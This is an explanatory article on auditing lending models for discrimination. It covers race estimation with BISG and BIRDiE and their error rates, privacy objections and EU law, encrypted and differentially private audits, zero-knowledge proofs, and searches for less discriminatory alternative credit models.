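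Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant lives in an area that is home to 0.04% of all Black residents of the country and 0.01% of all white residents. Multiplying the percentages for each group gives 0.40 × 0.04 = 0.016 for Black and 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006 for white. The probability that the applicant is Black is 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.006), or about 73%.

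The second term is the share of each group's national population that lives in the area, which is easy to confuse with the area's racial makeup. The United States has roughly 40 million Black and 190 million white residents, so the area in the example has about 16,000 Black and 19,000 white residents. Although white people are a slight majority there, the address raises the probability that the applicant is Black from 40% to 73%. This is because the surname figure already accounts for white people being more numerous nationally, and Black people make up a much larger share of this area than of the country.

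A later version, BIFSG, adds first names. If 0.02% of Black people and 0.04% of white people have the applicant's first name, the products become 0.016 × 0.02 and 0.006 × 0.04, and the probability of being Black falls to 57%.

These calculations are correct only if surname and place are independent within each race. For example, a Black person named Washington must be as likely as other Black people to live in any given area. Xin and colleagues say this assumption is often implausible, partly because relatives who share a surname may live near each other.

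### Likeliest race or probabilities as weights

An auditor can use these probabilities to assign each applicant the most likely race, or can use them as weights. With weights, an applicant with a 73% chance of being Black counts as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a white one.

The choice of method can matter a great deal in a legal case. In 2013 the CFPB used BISG in a case that cost the car lender Ally $98 million. Critics said the method exaggerated racial gaps. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) examines when this happens.

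Chen and colleagues imagine two neighborhoods of equal size. The richer one is 70% group A and 30% group B, and the poorer one is the reverse. The auditor knows only where people live and assigns each person the most likely race, which puts everyone in the richer neighborhood in group A and everyone in the poorer one in group B. The table shows the results for four lending policies. Their paper uses two of them, one based on income alone and one that favors group B. The other two apply the same arithmetic to a lender that favors group A.

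| Lending policy | Approvals in richer area (A / B) | Approvals in poorer area (A / B) | True gap | Gap using likeliest race | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income alone decides | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Income matters, and lender favors B | 70% / 80% | 20% / 30% | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Income matters, and lender favors A | 80% / 60% | 40% / 20% | 36 points | 48 points | 19 points |
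| Income is irrelevant, and lender favors A | 70% / 50% | 70% / 50% | 20 points | 8 points | 3 points |

In an example where lenders decide on income alone, the true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns each applicant the most likely race counts the approved members of B as A and the rejected members of A as B, so the gap appears to be 100 points. This exaggeration occurs when approval rates differ widely between neighborhoods, as they usually do where income and race are correlated.

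The weights measure the approval gap correctly if approval does not depend on race among people with the same surname and address. If group B is approved less often than group A among these people, the weights make the gap look too small, and if it is approved more often, they make the gap look too large.

The lender that ignores income and favors A is the most troubling case for an auditor, because it discriminates only by race, yet each approach detects less than half of the 20-point gap. Both are better at detecting gaps between neighborhoods than unequal treatment within the same neighborhood.

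Many auditors assign a race only when its probability exceeds a cutoff, such as 80%, and leave out everyone else. In the example, that cutoff would leave out everyone. When Chen and colleagues tried different cutoffs on public mortgage data, using only location to predict race, the estimated gap was generally too large, by an amount that depended heavily on the cutoff. The weighted estimate tended to be too small. An auditor who reports both estimates at least shows how much the finding depends on the method.

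### The range of gaps that fits the data

Even two estimates can give a false impression of precision. According to a summary by Xin and colleagues, Nathan Kallus, Xiaojie Mao and Angela Zhou showed in 2022 that proxy data are generally consistent with a range of possible gaps, and developed a way to calculate the limits of that range.

The range can be wide, as it is for the lender that ignores income. The auditor sees that this lender approved 64% of applicants in the richer area and 56% in the poorer one. If as many of those approvals as possible went to members of A, the gap would be 68 points in A's favor. If as many as possible went to members of B, it would be 52 points in B's favor. The true gap is 20 points, but the auditor cannot tell from these data alone even which group did better.

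A more precise proxy makes the range much narrower. If each neighborhood were 95% one group instead of 70%, the range for the same lender would be 8 to 28 points, all in favor of A. BISG is therefore most informative where surnames and neighborhoods differ sharply by group, and least informative for people with common surnames in mixed neighborhoods.

### How often the estimates are wrong

To measure BISG's error rate, researchers need people whose race they already know. *STRATA* (2025), which presents a rival model for fair-lending work, cites a test on Florida voter records in which BISG gave the wrong race for 15.1% of voters. It also missed 99% of those in the category "Other", so an audit that assigns each person's most likely race cannot detect discrimination against that group.

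Errors in estimated race do not cancel out when an auditor compares group averages, even if the estimates are 85% accurate overall. Xin and colleagues show that when an auditor uses estimated race in a regression, each group's result becomes a mixture of the true groups' results. Suppose 75% of the people the auditor labels Black are Black and the rest are white, while 5% of those labeled white are Black. If the true gap in approval rates is 10 percentage points, the measured gap is (0.75 − 0.05) × 10, or 7 points. The auditor would need about twice as many applicants to detect a 7-point gap as to detect a 10-point gap.

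Mixing always shrinks the gap in this example, but errors in real data can also enlarge it. Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voter records, which contain self-reported race, to average car-insurance premiums by ZIP code. BISG's errors varied with an area's racial makeup and economic conditions. They also correlated with differences in premiums that remained after controlling for other factors. Using estimated instead of self-reported race made some gaps look smaller and others larger. Average premiums by ZIP code only roughly reflect what each person pays, so the distortions may differ in size for loans.

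The evidence from lending is also mixed. Xin and colleagues cite two mortgage studies, from 2014 and 2018, in which BISG made racial gaps look larger than they were. A 2024 study of loan approvals, which used images to establish borrowers' race, found that BISG made gaps look smaller. A lender therefore cannot dismiss a gap just because the auditor used BISG, nor can the auditor assume that the true gap is larger.

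### Newer methods

The Census table covers only fairly common surnames, so BISG has little information about the rest. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) uses embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that similar names end up close together. An unlisted surname can then get an estimate from similar listed surnames. This should help most with rare names, including many from recent immigration, but the estimates still depend on the assumption that surname and place are independent within each race.

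Outside the United States, the main obstacle is that few countries have a table of surnames by race. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces the table with lists of names typical of each group, and still produces calibrated probabilities that a person belongs to a given group. This could make similar audits possible in Europe if someone can compile suitable lists.

Another approach is to keep the BISG probabilities and change how the auditor uses them. A method called BIRDiE, which Cory McCartan and colleagues published in 2025, treats surnames as a kind of natural experiment. Suppose two surnames are equally common in one neighborhood. Of the people with the first surname, 80% are Black, 20% are white, and the lender approves 54%. For the second surname the racial shares are reversed, and the lender approves 66%. If b and w are the approval rates for Black and white applicants, then:

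0.8b + 0.2w = 54

0.2b + 0.8w = 66

The solution is b = 50 and w = 70, a gap of 20 percentage points. Using the probabilities as weights would give a gap of 7 points. BIRDiE uses a statistical model to extend this reasoning to many surnames and places at once.

BIRDiE's result is correct only if surnames have no connection with approval among people of the same race in the same place. *ℓBISG* calls this assumption more plausible than the one behind the weights, that race has no connection with approval among people with the same surname and address. That seems right for an audit, since using the weights means assuming away the discrimination that an auditor is looking for. BIRDiE can still go wrong if surnames reflect wealth or national origin within a race. Chinese and Vietnamese Americans, for example, often have different surnames and may have different credit histories, but the Census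 table groups them together as Asian.

### Sex and other protected attributes

Estimating sex is easier, because first names are a strong clue. The Social Security Administration publishes the number of babies of each sex given each name in each year. If a name belongs to 900 women and 100 men, an applicant with that name has a 90% chance of being a woman. Lenders can sometimes estimate sex more accurately by using applicants' titles. Regulation B lets them ask for an optional title such as Ms. or Mr., according to the FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a manual for bank examiners.

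Errors about sex also tend to distort the measured gap less than errors about race. Men and women live in the same neighborhoods, so a wrong guess is less likely to be related to local income. If 97% of the labels for each sex are right, a true gap of 10 points appears as 9.4. The guesses are less accurate for names that both sexes use, such as Jordan, and for foreign names that are rare in US records.

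Lenders already have the data an auditor needs on some other protected attributes. A lender normally knows an applicant's age, which the law allows scoring models to use within limits. It is allowed to ask about marital status if the loan is secured, and it may learn about public assistance when the applicant lists sources of income.

Religion and disability are much harder to infer. The US census does not ask about religion, so no official table links surnames to faiths, and a name or address reveals almost nothing about disability. National origin falls in between, because a surname may point clearly to one country, but the Census table records only broad racial and ethnic groups. For these attributes an auditor usually has to survey applicants, and people with the most reason to fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer.

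### Linking loans to government records

An auditor can sometimes avoid guessing by matching borrowers to records in which they have already stated their race. Bakker and colleagues linked credit files to census data on a large scale. Voter files are easier to obtain, but only some states record race in them, and they leave out everyone who has not registered. Matching can fail when people move, change their names or share a name with someone else. If failed matches are more common among renters or immigrants, for example, the linked sample will not represent all applicants.

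For a mortgage lender, self-reported race is the best starting point. Its main weakness is that roughly one borrower in eight does not answer, but an auditor can see which records are affected. BISG covers almost everyone with a name and an address, but it misclassified about one person in seven in the Florida test, and the auditor cannot tell which ones. Linked records avoid this guesswork for the people they match, but no single error rate applies to them because the number of failed matches depends on the files. Most lenders also cannot get them, since census responses are confidential.

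Linked records may therefore be most useful for checking a proxy. A regulator could match a sample of a lender's applicants to voter files and count how many of those labeled Black or white really are. In the earlier example, 75% of the people labeled Black and 5% of those labeled white were Black. Dividing the measured gap of 7 points by the difference between those shares, 0.70, gives the true gap of 10 points. This correction works only if the labeling errors are unrelated to approval. Since Xin and colleagues found that such errors were related to insurance prices, the regulator would also need to compare approval rates for correctly and incorrectly labeled applicants in the matched sample.

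## Privacy objections to audits, and audits designed to meet them

Matching a lender's applicants to voter files would show how well a proxy works, but many people would object to having the applicants' names, finances and race in one place. Bouyamourn and Tolbert count privacy in favor of subsidies but don't say what the objections to audits are. There are several, and they differ in strength and in how far a careful design can meet them.

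### Objections on behalf of applicants

One objection to collecting race data is that someone will use it to discriminate. Regulation B bans lenders from asking about race on the reasoning that a loan officer who does not know an applicant's race cannot act on it. But a lender usually has the applicant's name and address, and an employee who wanted to discriminate could guess race from those. Mortgages offer a partial test, because mortgage lenders have recorded race for decades. Bhutta and colleagues found an unexplained gap in denials of only 1 to 2 percentage points, so recording race has not led to large differences in treatment. However, regulators read those records, which may deter misuse that would go unnoticed elsewhere.

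Data collected for an audit can also be misused later. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, warn of "function creep", in which a company gathers data for a fairness test and then finds another use for it. For example, a lender's marketing team might use the data to decide who sees an offer. European law forbids such reuse. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) gives the example of an employer that collects sensitive data to correct a biased hiring model and then uses it for something else, which would break both the EU AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Such a ban works only if someone notices the reuse, so deleting the data after each audit is a surer protection.

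Any sensitive file can be breached, so the privacy objection to an audit depends on how much risk the audit adds. Lenders already hold Social Security numbers, incomes and account details, and a thief gains little by also learning a customer's race. But exposing people's religion, disability or sexual orientation can put their jobs or safety at risk. The objection is strongest for these attributes, which are also the hardest for auditors to infer and which they would therefore have to ask about.

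Publishing audit data creates a further risk, because an outsider may work out whom a record describes. *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023) recounts a dispute over this in mortgage lending. In 2018 the CFPB decided to alter individual loan records before publishing them. Some industry groups wanted it to publish only totals, or nothing, but gave little evidence of danger. Consumer advocates replied that such records had been public for years with no sign that anyone had used them to harm borrowers. That is some evidence of safety, but a victim might never learn where a fraudster got the information. The CFPB concluded that the benefits justified the risk.

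*Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) attributes the lack of credit scores in public mortgage data to the fear that outsiders could identify borrowers. Omitting the scores to protect borrowers makes the data less useful to auditors.

One objection to estimating applicants' race is that they never agreed to it. An auditor may fill in an answer for someone who left the race question blank. Some scholars reply that statistical inference does not violate privacy. A surname table gives the same estimate for an applicant named Washington whether or not they ever answered a census, so the estimate reveals nothing the applicant said in confidence. That still leaves open whether a lender should attach the estimate to a customer's file, where it could do harm whether or not it is right.

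*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), an earlier version of the BIRDiE study, cites that reply but still urges care with individual predictions. BIRDiE needs probabilities that are right on average, not a confident guess about each person, so auditors have less reason to collect more personal data. LinkedIn went further by assigning no member a single race, saving no estimates, and letting members opt out, according to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024). An opt-out meets the objection about consent, but if many members of one group use it, the audit will miss them.

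An audit's results can be unreliable if the people it classifies don't trust it, even if nobody misuses their data. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race in its voluntary survey, and Osoba and colleagues report that these members differ systematically from those who have not. Some people skip surveys for reasons other than mistrust. Making the question compulsory may not help. US Treasury officials told government investigators that a compulsory question about race on tax forms could make people less willing to comply with tax law.

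Gupta and colleagues read 531 responses to a federal request for comments on measuring racial disparities. Nearly all the respondents wanted more data, and the few who raised privacy concerns still considered the data valuable. But the people and organizations that answer such requests are not a representative sample of the public, so this is weak evidence about how an ordinary loan applicant would feel.

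### The lender's worry about liability

Gupta and colleagues found that lenders and employers cited privacy and cost when they resisted collecting demographic data, even when the agency offered substantial safeguards. In some cases, they resisted because they feared what the data would show and the litigation or bad publicity that would result.

A company's objection to regulatory exposure differs from an objection on behalf of applicants, though the two are easy to confuse. Osoba and colleagues list "regulatory exposure under anti-discrimination law" alongside re-identification and misuse, and write that all these harms fall hardest on the people the measurement should protect. That is true of re-identification, but regulatory exposure falls on the company.

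Applicants' privacy and lenders' fear of lawsuits are separate objections to audits. Suppose an audit revealed only the gap in approval rates and nothing about any individual. Applicants would have little left to fear from it, but a lender worried about lawsuits would be no better off, because the gap is what a plaintiff wants to know. Better privacy technology therefore cannot remove the lender's objection, though a legal privilege, like the one for self-tests, or a duty to run the audit might.

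### What data minimization did to US government audits

Data minimization means collecting and keeping only the personal data that a task requires. The US government has applied it to itself for about 50 years. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits federal agencies to information they need for their legal duties and restricts sharing between them. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 generally requires them to get approval and seek public comment before they add a question to a form.

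In 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to check whether their programs served racial groups equally. Gupta and colleagues read the plans that 25 agencies published in response, in which 21 agencies cited missing demographic data as an obstacle. Thirteen offered at most a vague idea of how to get it. They also studied ten large agencies in detail, and none systematically collected demographic data that it could link to program results.

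Some agencies lacked data on race, and some resorted to guessing it. Confidentiality laws prevented the Internal Revenue Service from getting the data from the Census Bureau, so the Treasury estimated race statistically. Until the early 2020s, when food-stamp applicants did not state their race, officials recorded it by looking at them. The housing department asked about race only after it had approved a disaster grant, so nobody could compare approval rates by race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prevented the Department of Agriculture from collecting the data for many farm loans.

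The statutes were only part of the cause. In an earlier federal survey of 79 respondents from various agencies, 47 said statutes prohibiting data sharing made it hard to link records, and 66 said other regulations and policies did. Gupta and colleagues argue that agencies read unclear laws cautiously because they want to keep the public's trust. The researchers recommend approving data collection for fairness tests faster and giving access only to the team that runs the test. Many private lenders already restrict access in this way. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so agencies no longer have the duty that exposed these problems.

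### European law

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids organizations to process special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that sex and age are not on the list. A European lender can therefore compare men and women under the ordinary rules. Comparing ethnic groups is harder. Applicants may give explicit consent to the use of their ethnicity, but consent must be free, and people who need a loan may feel unable to refuse. Guessing ethnicity from surnames probably doesn't avoid the ban, because the guess is itself information about ethnic origin.

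Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act of 2024 would have let providers, the firms that develop AI systems, process special categories of data where strictly necessary to find and address bias. *It's complicated* (2025) notes that this exception covered only high-risk systems. The Act regulates AI systems according to risk, and its Annex III classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, unless their purpose is to detect fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must look for possible biases in their data and take measures against them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*.

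The exception never took effect in that form. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before Article 10(5) was due to apply. It replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a, which also covers systems that are not high-risk and deployers (the organizations that use a system). A bank that buys credit scores from another firm can now rely on the exception to test those scores for ethnic bias, whereas Article 10(5) would have allowed only the firm that built the model to do so.

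Article 4a comes with six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorized people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
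- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The ban on access by other parties makes external audits difficult, because a lender that relies on Article 4a cannot simply give its applicants' ethnicity data to a university or a monitor. Article 4a leaves unclear whether a hired auditor who works on the lender's own computers counts as another party. Because the lender must also delete the data, nobody can later check the audit's result against the original records. The exception therefore suits internal audits best.

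In January 2026, European data protection authorities recommended that such processing remain limited to what is strictly necessary and that the law clearly define its scope, National Law Review reports. The final text requires strict necessity for both providers and deployers, and leaves Article 9 of the GDPR unchanged. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in the same package in November 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*), but they are not part of this regulation.

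Article 4a lets lenders use data on ethnicity, but they still have to obtain it, and applicants can decline to answer. The new permission for deployers also does not require them to look for bias. Providers will have that duty under the high-risk rules for credit scoring, which the Omnibus postponed from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. A model already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although models for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A bank could therefore avoid the rules for years by keeping an old model without significant design changes.

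The European Union attributed the delay partly to late technical standards. The European Parliament's summary *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard, on quality management. The others were still in development, so lenders had no complete set of official standards for testing a credit model.

### A trusted third party

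One way to protect privacy is to leave the sensitive data with an organization that already holds it and let the auditor see only totals. Holstege and colleagues describe a Dutch audit that worked this way. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch agency for student grants used a simple formula to decide which students to investigate for wrongly receiving money. The formula gave more than 350,000 students risk scores based on their type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. The agency did not know the students' ethnic background, but the national statistics office had records of where they and their families came from.

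The statistics office supplied totals by migration background, and the auditors compared the groups without seeing any individual's origin. They found that the formula singled out students with a non-European background more often. In 2024 the government apologized and announced €61 million in compensation.

Holstege and colleagues then repeated the audit, this time looking for the disadvantaged groups without using ethnicity. Their software splits people into clusters with similar characteristics and looks for those that the formula treats unusually. The cluster with the highest rate of "high risk" labels consisted largely of vocational students who lived near their parents, and the official totals confirmed that this pattern matched the disadvantaged groups. A lender could run such a search today without collecting more data, and might learn that its model often refuses renters with one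 credit card. But without some data on ethnicity, it could not tell whether these refusals harmed one ethnic group more than another.

The third party in this design must match each person's background to the decision about them, so a breach or a dishonest employee there could expose everyone's data. Published totals can also reveal individual decisions. Suppose an auditor reports that a bank approved 9 of 20 Black applicants at a branch, then changes the figure to 8 of 19 after one person withdraws from the study. Anyone who knows who withdrew can infer that the bank had approved that person. For this reason, statistics offices often refuse to publish results for small groups.

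The linked records that Bakker and colleagues used show that the approach is technically possible for credit. But the researchers were studying credit scores in general and did not audit a particular lender.

### Encrypted joint computation

Encryption makes it possible to compute a gap without any one party seeing all the data. Osoba and colleagues describe a system of this kind that LinkedIn uses to test its recommendation software. One team holds estimates of members' race, and another holds the software's results. For a lender, the two could be a compliance team with race probabilities and a lending team with decisions:

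1. Each team encrypts its customer numbers with its own secret key, and then each set of numbers goes through the other team's key. The order of the keys makes no difference, so the same customer ends up with the same code in both files. The compliance team can match the files by these codes and then delete them.
2. The lending team encrypts its decisions with a method called additive homomorphic encryption. This lets someone else add the encrypted numbers together, or multiply them by known numbers, without being able to read them.
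3. The compliance team multiplies each encrypted decision by the probability that the applicant is Black and adds up the results.
4. The lending team decrypts only the total.

Suppose three applicants have probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 of being Black, and the lender approved the first and third. The encrypted total is 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.0. The probabilities add up to 1.5, so the estimated Black approval rate is 1.0 ÷ 1.5, or 67%. The compliance team handles the probabilities without names and never sees the decisions. The lending team learns the total but not the race estimate for any applicant.

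The encrypted calculation was accurate to within 0.0003 when LinkedIn tested its most complicated measure on synthetic data with known answers. The company has since used the system on two real recommendation programs and found no statistically significant bias against any group.

LinkedIn uses BISG, and encryption does not correct that method's errors. LinkedIn also leaves out residents of some states because of local privacy laws. The encryption does not prove that the team with the results entered the true ones. Both teams work for LinkedIn, which could estimate its members' race at any time from the names and locations it holds, so the design protects members more from a careless or curious team than from the company itself. Splitting the work between a bank and a statistics office would protect people better, although it is unclear whether sending encrypted data would satisfy Article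 4a in Europe.

The main cost was testing the software, which Osoba and colleagues report was at least ten times as expensive as for a comparable system with one party, because many errors appear only when the two sides interact. The system also needs a lot of computation because it repeats the encrypted sums 1,000 times to estimate how much of a gap could be due to chance, though it can run them in parallel.

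### Differential privacy

Encryption hides the inputs to an audit, but the published results can still give someone away, as the branch example shows. Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to the results. A method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one person's record and any set of results S:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. With ε = 0.5, changing one person's record can make any published result at most e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely. A reader of the result therefore learns little about whether the lender approved that person.

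An auditor can publish the number of approvals in a group after adding noise from a Laplace distribution centered on zero with scale 1/ε. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 times the scale. With ε = 0.5, the scale is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.8 people, however large the group. If the group's size is public, dividing 2.8 by that size gives the standard deviation of the noise in the approval rate. The table compares this with sampling error, which is how much the rate would typically vary by chance from one set of applicants to another.

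| Applicants in group | Privacy noise (ε = 0.5) | Sampling error (60% approval rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 points | 11 points |
| 100 | 2.8 points | 4.9 points |
| 500 | 0.6 points | 2.2 points |
| 5,000 | 0.06 points | 0.7 points |

The noise that differential privacy adds hardly matters for a group of 500, because chance already moves the approval rate more than three times as much. It makes the published rate nearly useless for a group of 20, but an audit of so few people could detect only a very large gap even without noise. Reliably distinguishing approval rates of 60% and 55% takes about 1,530 applicants in each group, and at that size the noise is under 0.2 points. Differential privacy therefore has little effect on a single comparison between large groups.

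Each further result that an auditor publishes weakens applicants' privacy unless the auditor adds more noise. If an auditor publishes approval rates by race and again by sex, each applicant appears twice and the two values of ε add up. To keep the total at 0.5, the auditor must give each table 0.25, which doubles the noise. Audits that break results down by branch, month, race and sex have many small groups and a lot of noise in each.

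The loss of accuracy from differential privacy falls mostly on small communities. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* reports that differential privacy in the 2020 US census reduced the counted population of Native American reservations with fewer than 5,000 people by 34% on average. Laplace noise alone would not lower counts on average, so the drop probably came from later adjustments that made the noisy counts consistent with each other. An auditor who publishes the noisy figures without such adjustments would avoid that bias but would occasionally report an impossible number, such as an approval rate above 100%.

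Whoever adds the noise still sees the true counts. The alternative is to add noise to each person's answer before anyone combines the answers, as LinkedIn does with members' self-reported race. With six racial categories, its system keeps the true answer with probability e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 5) and otherwise replaces it with one of the other five at random. LinkedIn set ε at 4.5, which keeps 95% of answers. At ε = 0.5 the system would keep only 25%, slightly more than the 17% that would match if it picked categories at random. Osoba and colleagues write that 4.5, on its own, is at the high end of the values that researchers consider strong protection. They rely mainly on encryption, prompt deletion and a minimum group size.

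### Zero-knowledge proofs

A lender may be willing to report its approval gap but not to show an auditor its model. A zero-knowledge proof lets the lender convince the auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that ties it to one model and one set of data without disclosing them. It then calculates the gap and produces a proof that the committed model and data give the reported figure. The auditor can check this proof quickly.

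*ZK-SR117* (2026) tried this on 32,768 real US mortgage applications from 2022, split into 32 batches of 1,024, with a separate proof for each. The combined gap in approvals was within 0.3 percentage points of the true value, a difference that random sampling could explain. Each proof took less than four seconds, so all 32 would take about two minutes one after another. At that speed, a lender could attach a new proof to every version of its model. This could solve a problem that arose at Upstart, which replaced its model before its monitor, Relman Colfax, had finished with the old one.

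A lender might also cheat by choosing test applications that make its model look fair. *ZK-SR117* proposes using an unpredictable number to select the sample. Or the lender might prove that one model is fair and then use a different one on customers. OATH, the system in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), addresses this by also checking that the lender uses the model it committed to for the vast majority of requests. *FairZK* (2025) likewise describes a way to prove that a model is fair without revealing it.

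These proofs help the lender more than they help applicants. They hide customer data and the model from the auditor, but the lender must still hold each applicant's race or an estimate of it. If those labels are wrong, the proof is still valid but the statistic is wrong. A proof also covers only a statistic chosen in advance. A proof about approval rates cannot show whether the model overstates a group's risk, and it does not let the auditor look for a fairer model.

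*ZK-SR117* is a demonstration, not a system that a bank uses. The designs that companies have used come from other industries. Besides LinkedIn, examples include Airbnb, which has used an outside partner to compare how often hosts accept guests of different races, and Meta, which has combined BISG with differential privacy to test who sees its advertisements. A US credit card issuer has its customers' names and addresses, so nothing technical prevents it from copying LinkedIn. But testing would be expensive, and the results could be evidence against the issuer in court, so few lenders are likely to try this unless a regulator requires it or protects them from the consequences.

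## How an audit finding becomes a changed model

An audit can show that a lending model treats groups unequally, but someone still has to find a less discriminatory alternative and persuade the lender to use it. How hard U.S. lenders look for such alternatives has depended largely on whether a regulator would ask about them.

### Two ways to search

In the older method, an analyst drops one variable, retrains the model on the others, and records how accuracy and approvals change. The analyst then restores that variable and drops the next. If a variable adds little accuracy but widens the gap in approvals between groups, the lender can leave it out.

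Suppose 1,000 White and 1,000 Black people apply to a lender, which approves the 1,020 with the lowest predicted risk. Its model uses payment history, debt relative to income, the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the average age of all accounts. The table gives invented results for this model and five alternatives.

| Model | AUC | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio |
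|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four inputs | 0.800 | 600 | 420 | 0.70 |
| Without payment history | 0.730 | 560 | 460 | 0.82 |
| Without debt relative to income | 0.780 | 604 | 416 | 0.69 |
| Without age of oldest account | 0.799 | 596 | 424 | 0.71 |
| Without average age of accounts | 0.798 | 594 | 426 | 0.72 |
| Without either age variable | 0.794 | 550 | 470 | 0.85 |

If the lender is willing to lose up to 1% of its AUC, an alternative model needs an AUC of at least 0.792. Removing payment history narrows the gap but lowers the AUC too much. Removing either age variable alone has almost no effect, because the model shifts its weight to the other one. Removing both raises the adverse impact ratio to 0.85 and keeps the AUC within the limit. Fifty more Black applicants and 50 fewer White applicants get loans. An analyst who removed only one variable at a time would miss this alternative.

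There are 100 ways to remove one input from a model with 100 inputs, but 4,950 ways to remove two and 161,700 to remove three. The newer method therefore uses a computer to generate many candidate models with different inputs and settings. The lender discards those that lose too much accuracy, then picks the remaining model with the smallest gap. This can work because there are often many models that predict default about equally well but approve different people.

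A few of the people Black and colleagues interviewed described searches of this kind, with thousands of candidates and a tolerance of 1% to 2%. Most said their firms mainly removed one input at a time, though many thought this method was too weak for complex models.

The choice of tolerance can decide whether a lender changes its model. With a tolerance of zero, the lender in the example would keep its original model. But a small loss of accuracy can be expensive. Suppose the lender earns 4 cents per dollar on a good loan and loses 40 cents on a bad one, as in the earlier mortgage example, and 51 of its 1,020 borrowers default. Two more defaults would cut its profit by about 5%. A lower AUC may cost nothing, however, if the new errors concern applicants far from the cutoff, whose decisions stay the same. A tolerance in dollars would show the financial effect more clearly than one in AUC,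 and some lenders forecast the dollars lost.

### How much a search can gain

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, designed a search that can also prove that there is nothing to find. It looks only at linear models, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and approve anyone above a cutoff. For a candidate model f, the problem is:

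minimize gap(f), subject to FNR(f) ≤ FNR₀ + ε and FPR(f) ≤ FPR₀ + ε

FNR, the false negative rate, is how often the model refuses people who would repay. FPR, the false positive rate, is how often it approves people who would default. FNR₀ and FPR₀ are the rates for the lender's current model, and ε is the tolerance. Gillis and colleagues limit both rates because the two errors cost the lender different amounts. A model could keep the same overall accuracy and still lose money by refusing fewer good borrowers and approving more bad ones.

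The search program rules out large families of models at once instead of trying them one by one. If it finishes, the model it returns has the smallest gap on those data of any linear model within the limits. It finished within the one-hour time limit in 14 of 18 tests. When it runs out of time, it still returns the best model found so far and a lower bound on the gap.

Gillis and colleagues ran their tests on three public datasets: a Fair Isaac credit dataset with 10,459 records, a German credit dataset with 1,000, and an income dataset with 32,561. They trained an ordinary model on 60% of each dataset, searched for an alternative on another 20%, and checked the result on the last 20%. They repeated this for two types of model and three market conditions. In each case, they tried to reduce the difference between groups in the rate of wrongful denials, or false negative rate (FNR).

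The largest improvement in the Fair Isaac data came from searching for an alternative to a standard logistic regression. The original model wrongly refused about half of all applicants who would have repaid, and this rate differed by 13.9 percentage points between people with thin files and everyone else. The alternative cut the gap to 3.3 points, with slightly fewer wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals. On the last 20% of the data, the gap fell from 10.2 to 2.3 points, but both error rates rose by about a point. Having a thin file is not a protected attribute, so these results are only indirect evidence about race.

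The gap shrank in all 18 tests on the data used for the search, and in 15 of them on new data. But the average reduction, calculated from the published results, was 5.3 percentage points on the search data and 2.4 on the new data. Any search that compares many models will select some that fit one sample by luck. The difference was largest in the small German dataset, where the average reduction fell from 10 points to 2.

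The study is good evidence that lenders can find models with smaller gaps, but weaker evidence that using them would cost lenders nothing. On the new data, only 2 of the 18 alternatives did at least as well as the original model on both kinds of error. In one test on the Fair Isaac data, the alternative approved 10.4% of the people who would default, compared with 6.0% for the original. Most alternatives refused fewer people who would repay but approved more who would default. A stricter cutoff might restore the balance, but it might also widen the gap again.

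Gillis and colleagues recommend treating an alternative as a reason to rebuild the model, not as a finished replacement. They also warn that a failed search proves little about models and data it didn't cover, since a nonlinear model or a new source of data might still do better.

### What happens inside a lender

Black and colleagues' interviews help explain why many findings never lead to a new model. Lenders in their study searched for alternative models mainly because regulators routinely examine them, a practice called supervision. In employment, by contrast, the federal agency mostly waits for a worker to complain. One lawyer said the lender searched for alternatives, and documented the searches, more to avoid "an unpleasant fair lending exam" than from fear of a lawsuit. Another interviewee said firms do this work only because "they're afraid of regulation."

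Regulators' habits also limit what firms test for. One engineer said that firms tested credit models mostly for race and sex, although the law covers other attributes, because they believed this satisfied regulators.

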